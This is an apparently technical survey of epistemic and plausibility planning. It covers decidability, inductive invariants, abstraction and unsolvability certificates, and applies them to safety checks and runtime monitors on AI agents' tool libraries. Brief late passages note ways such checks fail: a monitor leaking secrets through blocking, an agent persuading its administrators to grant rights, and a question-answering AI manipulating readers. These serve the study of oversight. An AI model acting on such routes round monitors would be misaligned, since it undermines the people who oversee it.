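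Every strong solution is a strong plausibility solution, every strong plausibility solution is a weak plausibility solution, and every weak plausibility solution is a weak solution. Strong and weak plausibility solutions differ only when several outcomes tie for most plausible. If the goal is heads, tossing a fair coin is a weak plausibility solution but not a strong one.

In the paper's main example, an agent stands at the top of a dark basement staircase and wants to reach the bottom unharmed. She is next to a light switch and believes, but does not know, that the bulb works. Tripping is the more plausible outcome if she descends in the dark, but she cannot trip with the light on.

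| Plan | Strong | Strong plausibility | Weak plausibility | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend in the dark | No | No | No | Yes |
| Flick the switch, then descend | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flick the switch; if the light stays off, switch off the power, replace the bulb and switch the power on again; then descend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third plan is available only if the library has an action for replacing the bulb. Without that action, no plan guarantees a safe descent. A planner limited to strong solutions then finds no plan, and one that accepts any weak solution may send her down in the dark. If the replacement bulb might also be broken, the third plan is no longer a strong solution.

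### The planning algorithm

The algorithm builds a tree that starts with the agent's initial information cell and grows one action at a time. At some nodes, the agent chooses an applicable action; at the others, the environment determines which of the resulting cells she ends up in. The algorithm does not extend a node whose cell satisfies exactly the same formulas as an earlier cell on the same branch.

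A node is solved if the goal is true there. A node where the agent chooses is also solved if at least one action leads to a solved node. Where the environment chooses, the condition depends on the kind of solution. A strong solution requires all outcomes to be solved, a strong plausibility solution requires all the most plausible ones, a weak plausibility solution requires at least one of the most plausible, and a weak solution requires at least one outcome of any plausibility. If the root is solved, the algorithm extracts the plan from the tree. Otherwise it reports that there is no plan.

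In the basement task without the replacement bulb, the agent can flick the switch or descend. After a flick, she is in one of two cells. If the light is on, descending is certain to reach the goal, so this node has a strong solution. If the light stays off, she knows that the bulb is broken, and descending reaches the goal only if she is lucky. The cell with the light on is more plausible, so "flick, then descend" is a strong plausibility solution. Flicking the switch back and forth soon leads to a cell that is already on the branch, where the algorithm stops. The agent can reach only 14 different cells, including the initial one.

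The proof that the algorithm always halts has three steps:

1. Each node has finitely many successors, because the library is finite and each action leads to finitely many cells.
2. No branch is infinite, because with finitely many facts there are only finitely many cells that formulas can tell apart, and a branch stops when it repeats one.
3. By König's lemma, an infinite tree whose nodes all have finitely many successors must contain an infinite branch. The tree is therefore finite.

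The algorithm also finds a solution of the chosen kind whenever there is one, so plan existence is decidable for all four kinds.

### When two models count as the same

The second step of the proof fails if the algorithm treats too many cells as different. When the standard definition of bisimilar states is applied to the ranking, it requires that if one world in a pair has a world at least as plausible as itself, the other has a matching one. Under this definition, a single fact p already gives infinitely many different models. For example, p can be true, false, true, false and so on along a chain of worlds ordered from most to least plausible. No world where p is false is more plausible than the first world. The third world has one above it, with a world where p is true above that. The fifth has two more changes in p above it than the third. Each world therefore differs from all those before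 it, and no two chains of different lengths match.

The agent's beliefs do not depend on most of these worlds. *Epistemic and Doxastic Planning* (Jensen, 2014) uses the chain with three worlds as an example. The first and third worlds have the same facts, so any condition true at the third is also true at the first. Since the first is more plausible, the third does not affect what the agent believes under any condition, and a planner can delete it.

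A better definition first groups the worlds that match and then ranks each group by its most plausible member. In the single-agent case, two worlds in the same cell match if the same facts hold in both. The smallest version of a cell is therefore a ranking of at most 2^n worlds, one for each possible combination of the n facts. For one fact p there are five such rankings: only p is possible, only ¬p is possible, or both are possible with p first, ¬p first or a tie. There are 149 for two facts, 1,091,669 for three and about 10^16 for four. Knowledge alone, without the ranking, would give 255 for three facts.

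*Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, 2016) extended the definition to several agents. Worlds with the same facts may still differ, because another agent may know more in one of them. The groups must reflect this, so the definition derives them from the matching itself and ranks worlds by group. Even so, the number of different models becomes infinite with two agents, as the generals' chain shows.

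The same definition works for three kinds of belief: conditional belief, belief to a certain degree, and *safe belief*, which no true information would overturn. A planner can therefore merge the same worlds whichever kind the goal mentions. The languages for the three kinds still differ in what they can express, according to the 2016 paper.

### The cost for one agent

Jensen determined how hard it is to decide whether a single agent has a strong solution when there is knowledge but no plausibility ranking. The problem is complete for each of these classes:

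| | Plans never have to branch | Plans may have to branch |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent sees everything** | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| **The agent sees only part of the situation** | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPTIME |

Adding a plausibility ranking does not change the 2-EXPTIME result. If all worlds and events are equally plausible, every outcome is a most plausible one, so strong plausibility solutions are the same as strong solutions. Finding them is therefore at least as hard as in the table. It is also no harder, because n facts give at most 2^((n + 1)·2^n) different cells, and a program can list them all and work backwards from the goal in doubly exponential time.

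For weak solutions, a program needs to find only one path through the cells, so exponential memory is enough, as it is for a single S5 agent without a ranking.

### Expecting to avoid a state and being unable to reach it

A plausibility model distinguishes whether the agent expects to avoid a forbidden state from whether that state can occur at all. In the basement, let the forbidden goal be "the agent is hurt". If she follows the plan "flick the switch, then descend", she expects to avoid being hurt, because in the most plausible outcome she walks down a lit staircase. But she could still be hurt, because if the bulb is broken, she descends in the dark and will probably trip.

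The two questions can also have different answers for a whole library. Suppose the only action is the open toss of the biased coin, and tails is forbidden. The agent expects heads on every toss, however many she plans, so a search for plausibility solutions to the forbidden goal finds none. But the first toss may land tails, so a checker that examined only expected outcomes would wrongly certify this library as safe.

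To find out whether the forbidden state can occur, the checker should look for weak solutions. In the 2013 definition, however, a weak solution must lead to a cell where the goal is true in every world, so the agent knows she has reached it. If she shuffles the coin under a cup, tails may occur without her noticing. No plan that consists only of shuffling is a weak solution for "tails", because she always considers heads possible too. The checker should therefore use the goal "the agent considers tails possible", which is true in a cell exactly when at least one of its worlds has tails.

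Andersen and colleagues point out that a search for strong plausibility solutions can ignore all but the most plausible cells, so it never expands more nodes than a search for strong solutions. A safety check cannot ignore the other cells, because one of them may contain the forbidden state. *Towards Theory-of-Mind agents using Automated Planning and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Andersen, 2015) goes further by letting an agent with limited memory discard possibilities that she does not believe in. A revision procedure repairs her model if she turns out to be wrong. This may help an agent that can recover from a surprise, but a checker that discarded the same possibilities could miss a violation.

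An agent can also make a new plan when something unexpected happens, as the 2013 paper suggests. This may be enough in the basement example, because if the light stays off, the agent can stop and look for a new strong plausibility solution before she descends. Replanning comes too late if the unexpected outcome is itself the forbidden state, as when the coin lands tails.

A plausibility ranking also does not show how likely the expected outcome is. The more plausible of two events may happen 51% or 99% of the time. Even if each of 20 independent steps goes as expected 95% of the time, the whole plan will go as expected only about 36% of the time.

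### Undecidability with several agents

*Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models* (Bolander and Grosinger, 2026) uses models with several agents, each with its own links and its own ranking. An agent's ranking compares any two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart in advance, but it does not have to compare every pair. The pairs it compares include all those that the agent will be unable to tell apart afterwards.

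Every planning task with S5 agents can become a plausibility task of this kind. The conversion makes two worlds equally plausible for an agent if the agent has a link between them, and incomparable otherwise. It treats events the same way, so no world or event is strictly more plausible than another.

The product update preserves this arrangement. Two new worlds (w, e) and (v, f) are equally plausible for an agent exactly when w and v are equally plausible and so are e and f, which is also the condition for a link between the new worlds. In every state that a plan can reach, each agent therefore believes exactly what it knows, and the facts and links are the same as in the original task. A sequence of actions therefore solves one task exactly when it solves the other.

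An algorithm for plausibility planning with several agents would also decide whether a plan exists for S5 agents. Aucher and Bolander proved that no algorithm can do this, even for two agents and actions that change no facts. The problem remains undecidable when the forbidden goal concerns only knowledge or plain facts rather than belief.

This argument requires preconditions that mention knowledge, as is usual in epistemic planning. Bolander and Grosinger allow only conditions about facts. For such libraries, plausibility planning is decidable with any number of agents. The proof extends the automaton method for T(0, 0). As the automaton reads two histories side by side, it can also track which one is more plausible. It starts with the ranking of the two initial worlds and, whenever it reads two events that are not equally plausible, replaces it with their ranking. Because the latest such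 pair takes priority, the final ranking is correct. "Agent a believes φ" means that φ is true at the end of the most plausible histories that a cannot tell apart from the actual one, and an automaton can check this.

### Warning somebody who expects the wrong outcome

In Bolander and Grosinger's example, a robot named Rob helps a human named Hanna. Hanna is about to put the contents of a sugar dispenser into her coffee, but the dispenser contains salt. Rob knows this, and knows that Hanna believes it is sugar. If she pours it and takes a sip, she will be disgusted, although she expects to be delighted.

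A formula U describes the undesirable states, here those where Hanna is disgusted. She has a false expectation if she expects U to be false after her actions but it is true. The agent in the basement example also has a false expectation if she flicks the switch and descends when the bulb is broken.

Rob can tell Hanna that the dispenser contains salt. Unlike the public announcements in Anne and Bill's puzzle, this announcement deletes no worlds. It has two events, one that can occur only if the dispenser contains salt and one that can occur only if it does not. Hanna finds the first more plausible because she trusts Rob. Her ranking of events takes priority over her earlier ranking of worlds, so the world with salt moves to the top.

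An announcement of φ is *relevant* to a given sequence of actions if three conditions hold:

- The current state is not undesirable.
- The actions lead to an undesirable state, but the person expects a desirable one.
- If somebody announces φ first, the person correctly expects the actions to end in an undesirable state.

The announcement changes what Hanna expects, but she will still be disgusted if she pours and sips. She can now choose differently, for example by drinking her coffee without sugar. For a checker that treats disgust as the forbidden goal, "pour, then sip" is a violation with or without the announcement. Adding announcements to an unsafe library can never make it safe, because every earlier plan remains available.

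The right moment for an announcement depends on what else may happen. A warning about the salt saves Hanna's coffee if it comes before she pours. If it comes later, it can still prevent the salty sip, but she has to make a new cup. In a longer example, Hanna's backpack has a hole, and her raincoat has fallen out without her noticing. She may go hiking or stay at home, and at first a warning about the hole matters only if she goes hiking. Once she picks up the backpack, the warning matters in every remaining future, and she can still easily fetch the coat. If the warning came on the mountain, she would have to travel home for it.

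In some cases no announcement can correct a mistaken expectation. Suppose Hanna stays at home to read on her tablet and does not expect the battery to run out. Her mistake is about the event, not the present facts. Rob's announcement can only reorder the worlds, and when she starts reading, the ranking of the events takes priority over that order, so she still expects the battery to last.

Bolander and Grosinger proved that if U concerns only plain facts, a program can decide whether a relevant announcement exists, and find one, in polynomial time. The program first applies the given actions to the current state and marks the outcomes where U is true. It then collects the initial worlds from which at least one of the most plausible outcomes avoids U. These worlds support the person's false hope, so the program proposes announcing that none of them is actual. In the coffee example, it collects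 only the world with sugar, and the announcement amounts to "the dispenser does not contain just sugar". If this announcement does not correct the expectation, no other announcement will. The announcement may be longer than necessary, and finding the shortest equivalent formula is NP-hard.

This result is compatible with undecidability because the program checks only the one sequence of actions it is given. A safety checker has to rule out violations in infinitely many sequences. The time limit is also polynomial in the size of the state after the actions, which can be exponentially larger than the input, as when general a secretly sets the digits of a code.

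Rob also has to consider actions that Hanna does not think possible. If she wrongly believes that a box is locked, she thinks it can't be opened and would be surprised if somebody opened it. If "the box is open" is the forbidden goal, a search limited to actions that Hanna considers applicable would miss the violation, but a search of the whole library finds it after one step.

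## Checks that are sound but do not always answer

No algorithm can decide safety for every library, but a checker can still be *sound*, meaning that it never calls an unsafe library safe. When it cannot establish safety, it may stop without a verdict or keep running. Most sound methods look for a simple description that covers every reachable state and excludes the forbidden ones.

### Inductive invariants

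An *inductive invariant* is a formula that meets three conditions:

- It is true in the initial state.
- Whenever it is true in a state, it is still true after any applicable action from the library.
- It contradicts the forbidden goal.

A library with an inductive invariant is safe for the given starting state, because the invariant is true there and no action can make it false.

In the generals' task, suppose the forbidden goal is m_a ∧ m_b, "the messenger is in both camps". Its negation, ¬(m_a ∧ m_b), is an inductive invariant. It is true in s0 because the messenger is only with a. In the actions of Bolander and colleagues, every event sets both m_a and m_b, and none sets both to true, so the negation is true after every action, however many worlds the state has. This proves safety in one step, although the state space is infinite.

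Negating the forbidden goal does not always work. In the example with three blocks, "A is on B and B is on A" can never happen, but its negation is not inductive. The negation is true in a state whose facts contradictorily include that A is on the table, B is on A, and nothing is on A or B. Moving A onto B then makes the negation false. No plan reaches this impossible state, but the second condition covers every state where the formula is true, reachable or not.

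The remedy is a stronger formula that excludes the impossible states too:

- At most one of "nothing is on A", "B is on A" and "C is on A" is true.
- At most one of "nothing is on B", "A is on B" and "C is on B" is true.
- A is not on B while B is on A.

Every action that puts a block on A requires that nothing is on A and then makes that fact false, and every action that takes a block off A does the reverse. The first two conditions therefore stay true. The third stays true because A can move onto B only if nothing is on A. Given the first two conditions, this implies that B is not on A, and the same holds with A and B swapped. The formula is true for 960 of the 4,096 sets of facts, far more than the 13 real arrangements, but none of the 960 is forbidden.

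### Invariants about knowledge

An invariant may also mention what agents know. Infinitely many epistemic states may then satisfy it, so a checker cannot test them one by one. It can instead translate statements about the state after an action into statements about the state before it. For an event e, let [e]φ be the formula that is true at a world w beforehand exactly when φ is true at (w, e) afterwards. The translation follows from the product update:

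| Formula | Translation |
|---|---|
| [e]p | The formula that e assigns to p, or p itself if e assigns nothing |
| [e]¬φ | ¬[e]φ |
| [e](φ ∧ ψ) | [e]φ ∧ [e]ψ |
| [e]K_a φ | K_a(pre(f) → [f]φ) for every event f that a considers possible when e happens |

Here pre(f) is the precondition of f. Applying the rules repeatedly moves the brackets further into the formula until they disappear, leaving an ordinary epistemic formula. An action with marked event e preserves φ if φ ∧ pre(e) → [e]φ is true in every epistemic state.

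Take the forbidden goal K_a m_b, "a knows that the messenger is with b". An automaton showed earlier that no plan reaches it. Its negation is also an inductive invariant, which the checker can confirm by translating K_a m_b for each of the two actions:

- When a sends the messenger, a considers both delivery and capture possible. Capture can happen anywhere and makes m_b false, so the translation contains K_a ⊥, "a considers no world possible". This is never true in S5, so K_a m_b is false afterwards.
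- When b sends the messenger back, a recognises the delivery, which makes m_b false. The translation is K_a ¬(d ∧ m_b). But the delivery requires d ∧ m_b to be true, and an S5 agent cannot know something false. So K_a m_b is again false afterwards.

The translation's rule for K copies the inner formula once for each event that the agent considers possible. With ten events and a formula of depth 3, there may be 1,000 copies. In *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) avoid the translation with an algorithm that searches directly for a state that satisfies a formula about actions. A checker can use it to look for a state where φ is true before an action and false after it. They proved that this satisfiability problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that a "yes" answer has a proof checkable in exponential time, and that no problem with this property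 is harder.

That result covers actions without postconditions and agents whose links meet no conditions. Its hardness proof also needs formulas that offer a choice between actions, and checking one action at a time does not require such formulas. Aucher and Schwarzentruber left the complexity under S5 open. The translation still works under S5 and with postconditions, so the check always ends. If the depth of the invariant has a fixed limit, the translated formula is only polynomially longer than the original, and the check needs only polynomial memory.

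### Safe libraries without an invariant

Some safe libraries have no inductive invariant that an epistemic formula can express. If every safe library had one, a checker could list all epistemic formulas, test each one for the three conditions, and eventually confirm every safe library, which no program can do.

A richer language does not remove the limit. Suppose formulas can also contain the phrase "after every sequence of actions from this library". Then "after every sequence, the forbidden goal is false" is an inductive invariant for every safe library. But testing whether it is true in the initial state requires answering the original question. Aucher and Schwarzentruber note that satisfiability also becomes undecidable when a language can express such unlimited repetition.

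The Rule 110 library whose only action is F has no epistemic invariant for the start 0011100 and the forbidden goal "the cell to the right of the actual world contains 0". The proof that this library is safe relies on every cell further right containing 0, but a formula of modal depth k depends only on worlds within k links of the actual one.

Suppose some formula φ of depth k were an inductive invariant for this library. Take a reachable state with a long line of worlds and change one symbol, more than k cells to the right, from 0 to 1. φ is still true. A 0 with a 1 on its right becomes 1, so each use of F brings the stray 1 one cell closer, until it is next to the cell that must not become 0. If the actual world contains 1 then, the three symbols are 111, and the next use of F turns the middle one into 0. The actual world contains 1 at least every second step, so we can choose the distance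 of the stray 1 to make this happen. Every action preserves φ, so φ would be true in the forbidden state, which contradicts the third condition.

Even when an invariant exists, finding it may be hard. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, tested several programs on a puzzle about mending fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. A one-line invariant, that twice the number of matches is less than the number of fuses, proves some versions unsolvable. The model checker nuXmv, which searches for invariants automatically, had difficulty finding it.

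### Abstraction and false alarms

A checker can also use *abstraction*, which replaces the task with a simpler one that allows every plan of the original and perhaps more. If no plan reaches the forbidden goal in the simpler task, none does in the original. If some plan does, the checker still has to find out whether that plan works in the original task.

Suppose the generals' library also lets general a attack once a knows that the messenger has arrived. The new action has the precondition K_a m_b and makes a new fact x, "a has attacked", true. The forbidden goal is x. The library is safe, because a never knows that the messenger has arrived.

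The simplest abstraction keeps only the facts in the actual world. It cannot represent the condition K_a m_b, so the checker replaces it with m_b, which is weaker because whatever an S5 agent knows is true. Only four abstract states are reachable:

| Abstract state | Actions that lead there from the start |
|---|---|
| {d, m_a} | None |
| {d, m_b} | Send |
| {d, m_b, x} | Send, attack |
| {d, m_a, x} | Send, attack, reply |

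The checker raises an alarm for "send, attack". When it replays this plan in the original task, the attack is inapplicable because agent a still considers capture possible. This false alarm is known in the abstraction literature as a *spurious* counterexample.

The checker can now refine the abstraction by also recording whether K_a m_b is true. The translation shows that both messages leave it false. Only two abstract states are then reachable, and the attack is applicable in neither, so the checker can certify the library.

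*Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) automates this process for tasks with plain facts. Its algorithm starts with an abstraction that ignores all facts, searches for an abstract plan, tests whether the plan is feasible and refines the abstraction if it is not. With finitely many facts, the process ends once the abstraction includes them all, if not sooner. In epistemic planning there is always another formula about knowledge to add, so the process may never end. If it ends with a certificate, "the state matches one of the abstract states found" is an inductive invariant. Tracking finitely many epistemic formulas can therefore never certify the Rule 110 library.

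The same idea helps with numbers. Planning with unbounded numbers is undecidable even without epistemic goals, so Wang and Abdulaziz first look for a finite range for each number. Suppose a robot's battery starts at 1,000,000 units, and each move requires at least 1 unit and uses 1. Extending the range one unit at a time would take a million steps, so their method extends it to the next value in a short list of thresholds taken from the task's constants. The lower end drops from 1,000,000 to 1 and then to 0, where no action can extend it further. The resulting range, 0 to 1,000,000, includes every value the battery can reach and possibly some it can't.

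If an action adds a unit without any condition, the method would find no finite upper limit, even though the number may have one in practice. In the cellar puzzle, a counter of lit matches appears unbounded because its limit follows only indirectly, from the fact that the agent can light each match at most once.

### Certificates that no plan exists

Anyone can replay a violation that a planner finds, but a report that there is none could be the result of a bug. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found defects in five solvers, including z3 and clasp, both of which sometimes reported that a solvable problem had no solution. In a safety check, such an error would certify an unsafe library as safe.

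*Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) has the planner output an inductive invariant along with its answer. This certificate describes a set of states that includes the initial state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of. A separate program checks these three properties. The blocks formula above is such a certificate. Every unsolvable classical task has one, because the set of all reachable states always qualifies.

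The check takes polynomial time in the size of the task and the certificate if the certificate uses a suitable format. One such format is a list of conditions that each involve at most two facts, as in the blocks example. But the certificate may be exponentially longer than the task. Wang and Abdulaziz note that this is unavoidable in the worst case unless NP equals PSPACE.

*A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) made certificates easier to combine. Its proofs are about *dead* states, which no successful plan passes through. A proof contains definitions of sets of states, simple statements about them that a program can check directly, and a series of steps that each apply one of eleven rules. Under one rule, for example, a set of states is dead if its actions lead only back into the set or into dead states, and all goal states in the set are dead. The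 proof is complete once it shows that the initial state or every goal state is dead. Different parts of a proof can use different formats, so a planner can combine several methods of ruling states out.

Eriksson and colleagues tested both approaches on unsolvable tasks, many of them from a planning competition. Planners had 30 minutes per task and the certificate checker had four hours, each with 2 GiB of memory. In the table, h^max is a method that ignores any facts an action makes false, and merge-and-shrink is a form of abstraction.

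| Experiment | Planner's method | Solved without certificates | Certificates produced | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 702 tasks | h^max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| | Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |
| 2018, 697 tasks | h^max | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| | Merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| | Clause learning | 385 | 386 | 383 |

By 2018, the checker could verify almost every proof that a planner produced. The main obstacle was that planners could not solve many of the tasks. For merge-and-shrink, the new proofs were often much smaller than certificates in the older format. In one extreme case, the proof took up 60 KiB and the corresponding certificate 19.2 GiB.

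The checks also rejected the clause-learning planner's initial proofs for two groups of tasks. Eriksson and colleagues found that the program used a stronger method than the one in its published description, and the proofs passed once they included the missing information.

Later certificates cover more kinds of claim. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses an invariant about both the state and the cost so far to prove that no plan costs less than a given amount. If every action costs 1, a certificate for the amount 50 proves that no sequence of fewer than 50 actions reaches a forbidden state, but it does not rule out longer sequences that do.

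Wang and Abdulaziz certify unsolvability for tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. They translate each task into a network of automata with clocks, analyse it with an ordinary model checker, and check the resulting certificate with a verified program. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked that the translation preserves every plan. The system proved 75 of 397 benchmark instances unsolvable. It ran out of time on 176 and out of memory on 135, and gave no verdict on the other 11. nuXmv, the best of the unverified programs they compared, proved 146 unsolvable.

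### Rejecting, restricting or monitoring

If a checker returns no verdict, the library may be safe or unsafe. The people responsible for the library can reject it, restrict it until a check succeeds, or accept it and monitor the planner's actions.

Rejection is the only one of these policies that requires no further analysis. Philipp follows it for solver answers, which count only if a verified checker accepts their certificates. A checker that rejects some correct certificates loses coverage but stays sound. The loss can be large. A reviewer who required a certificate from the clause-learning planner would have rejected 314 of the 697 tasks in the 2018 experiment, all of which were unsolvable and therefore safe. Those tasks were benchmarks meant to be difficult, so the rejection rate may be lower for everyday libraries. Developers can also reduce the loss by writing an invariant themselves,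 since checking one is easier than finding it.

A library can be restricted by deleting actions, replacing conditions about knowledge with conditions about plain facts, or limiting the number of actions in a plan. Limiting the number of actions always makes the check decidable. Deleting actions cannot make a safe library unsafe, because every remaining plan was already possible. Adding a precondition can, when actions affect knowledge. Suppose a can send the messenger whether or not a has decided to attack, and the forbidden goal is K_b d. Then b learns nothing about the decision from the messenger's arrival, and the library is safe. If a developer adds the precondition d to the delivery event, b learns d as soon as the messenger arrives. In classical planning, a stricter precondition can only remove plans, but here it also changes what the agents can infer.

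One can also narrow the question without changing the library. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) counts a violation only if it occurs in a plan that reaches the planner's own goal and contains no shorter plan that reaches it. Suppose general a's planner has the goal K_b d, and K_a K_b d is forbidden. One message achieves the goal, but the violation also requires a reply, so it does not count. Excluding it is reasonable if the planner stops after the first message, but the check gives no protection if b can reply anyway or if the planner later receives a new goal.

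While the planner runs, a monitor computes the state each action would produce and blocks the action if the forbidden goal would be true there. Each check terminates, whatever actions are in the library. Evaluating an ordinary epistemic formula takes polynomial time in the size of the state, but the state may become very large, as when general a secretly sets the digits of a long code. For actions that change no facts, Aucher and Schwarzentruber give an algorithm that works from the initial state and the list of actions without building the later states. It uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

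Such a monitor prevents every violation if the planner is the only agent that acts, the model is accurate, and doing nothing is always possible. The monitor needs to look only one action ahead, so undecidability does not affect it. However, the planner may get stuck if the monitor blocks every action that would help the planner reach its goal.

Looking one action ahead is not enough if other agents can act too. Suppose "the enemy has the messenger" is forbidden, and the enemy may capture the messenger on the way. Sending the messenger does not itself make this true, so the monitor allows it and then cannot block the capture, when it should have blocked the departure. Deciding how early to intervene requires determining which violations other agents could still cause, which is again a reachability question.

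The monitor must also detect which event has happened. If it observes only what general a observes, it cannot distinguish delivery from capture after the messenger leaves. It could block every action after which a would consider a forbidden state possible, but it would then block the first message even if the messenger were certain to arrive.

When the forbidden state is one in which an agent knows a secret, blocking an action may reveal that secret. Suppose b asks whether a has decided to attack (d), and K_b d, the state in which b knows that a has, is forbidden. The monitor lets a's planner answer "no" when that is true, but blocks the answer "yes". If b knows how the monitor works, b can infer from silence that the answer is "yes". A model of the monitored system therefore has to treat blocking an answer as an epistemic action that affects what b knows.

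## What the theorems say about checks on AI planners

An AI agent's software tools form an action library. Each tool is an action, its input checks are preconditions, and its changes to files, databases and accounts are postconditions. Most such tools have no conditions about what anybody knows, but the safety question can still become undecidable if the state can grow without limit through counters, or through new objects and permissions.

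| Source of growth | What grows | Undecidable with | Decidable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about knowledge | Worlds and links | Two S5 agents and preconditions of depth 1 | Conditions that mention only facts |
| Counters | Numbers | Two numbers and one fact | One or two numbers and no facts |
| New objects and permissions | The table of access rights | Commands that create objects and perform several operations | One operation per command, or no new objects |

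### Counters

Many tools change numbers, such as a bank balance or a shop's stock. In *simple numeric planning*, a state is a list of whole numbers, every action adds a fixed amount to each, and preconditions and goals are linear inequalities such as x − 2y ≤ 10. Most versions also allow true-or-false facts.

A two-counter machine is easy to write in this form. Two numbers, x and y, hold the counters, and one fact for each program line records whether that line is current. The instruction "add one to counter 1 and go to line 5" becomes an action that requires the fact for its line, adds 1 to x and makes line 5 current. A conditional line becomes two actions, one that requires x ≤ 0 and one that requires x ≥ 1. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, trace this encoding to Helmert (2002). Gnad and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single fact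 is enough. According to *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning*, the problem stays undecidable even if no condition compares one number with another.

Without facts, the problem is undecidable for three numbers and decidable for one. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that the remaining case, two numbers, is decidable. In their example, x and y start at 0. Action a requires x ≤ 0 and adds 1 to y, while action b requires y ≥ 1, adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y. Repeating a gives the states (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) and so on. Their algorithm stores this series as a starting point and a step. The first use of b gives the series (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), .... After that, only b is applicable, and repeating it until it no longer is gives (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), .... Searching over series instead of single states always ends, even though the library can reach infinitely many states, so the algorithm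 can certify that y never becomes negative.

Almost no real library has only two numbers and no facts. Finding a finite range for each number, as Wang and Abdulaziz do, is more useful in practice, but even two balances between 0 and 1,000,000 have about 10^12 combinations.

### New objects and permissions

Security researchers encountered undecidability decades before the work on epistemic planning. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models the permissions on a computer as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, performs a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it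 into a cell that did not contain it before.

No algorithm can decide for every set of commands whether a right can leak. The proof builds a Turing machine's tape out of subjects, each representing one square. Each subject owns the next, which puts the squares in order, much as alternating links do in an epistemic state. The symbol in a square is represented by a right that its subject has over itself. The subject at the head's square also has a right over itself that represents the machine's internal state. When the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject and makes the previous end subject its owner. The right that represents the halting state leaks exactly when the machine halts. Harrison and colleagues encoded a universal machine to obtain a single set of commands for which the question is undecidable, as Lê Cong and colleagues later did for an epistemic library.

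If no command creates anything, the table cannot grow, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. If every command performs a single operation, the problem is NP-complete. The second restriction rules out even a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner, because that takes two operations.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the proof for single-operation commands. The proof assumed that deletions never help to cause a leak. Suppose the table has one cell and it already contains the right. Adding the right again is not a leak, but deleting it and then adding it is. The result still holds under the corrected proof. Tripunitara and Li also proved that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can ever gain a particular right to a particular object, which is closer to the question of whether an agent can reach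 a forbidden goal.

Individual cases can still be easy. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file, nobody has the right to read anything, and six commands create and destroy subjects and objects, transfer ownership and grant read access. The table of access rights can grow forever, but only someone who already has read access to an object can grant it, so "nobody has read access" is an inductive invariant.

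An AI agent has a library of this kind if it can open accounts, create files or start other agents and share its permissions with them. Before testing for leaks, Harrison and colleagues recommend removing the subjects who could grant the right but are trusted by the owner not to, because otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe". For an AI agent, these subjects might be its human administrators. The certificate then holds only if the agent never persuades them to grant the right.

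### Arbitrary programs

Some researchers argue more generally that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers properties of what a program computes, such as never outputting the word *yes*, but not properties of its text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

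Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of argument to harm. For any Turing machine T and input I, they describe a program that runs T on I and then harms humans. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given program does harm would solve the halting problem.

A library check does not have to analyse this program. If the library contains the harmful action and the planner can use it from the start, the checker returns "unsafe" regardless of what T does. If the library is safe, no program that acts only through it can cause the harm.

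Rice's theorem does not apply directly to action libraries. An algorithm can always determine whether a classical planning task has a solution, even though some tasks have one and others do not. Proving a class of libraries undecidable requires a translation of machines into that class, and whether one exists depends on what the actions can test and change.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted classes of programs will help with a superintelligence, because they expect its program to be fully general and to take the state of the world as input. Such a program is hard to analyse, but its tools could still be restricted. Their objection that an AI with very limited tools may be of little help against epidemics or poverty is harder to answer. They also warn that an AI which only answers questions might manipulate the people who read its answers. A library that models "send an answer"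 as a harmless action would leave out this risk.

### All hardware and all future versions

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to finite computers and self-modifying systems. It defines an alignment property as a set of functions that count as safe behaviour. A universal verifier would decide, for any program, whether it computes one of these functions. The main theorem states that no verifier of highly expressive AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once.

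No algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds. For unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem. For finite hardware, the proof uses a theorem that Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. For every Turing machine M, there is a logical formula that describes a complete halting run of M on a finite grid of times and tape squares. Some finite structure satisfies this formula exactly when M halts, so the formula's negation holds in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations.

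Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite configuration. That is often all a developer needs, since an agent runs on particular machines with particular tools. The undecidability theorems about action libraries also assume that one algorithm has to handle the whole class, always halt and never be wrong.

For self-modifying systems, the paper considers a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that permanent certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

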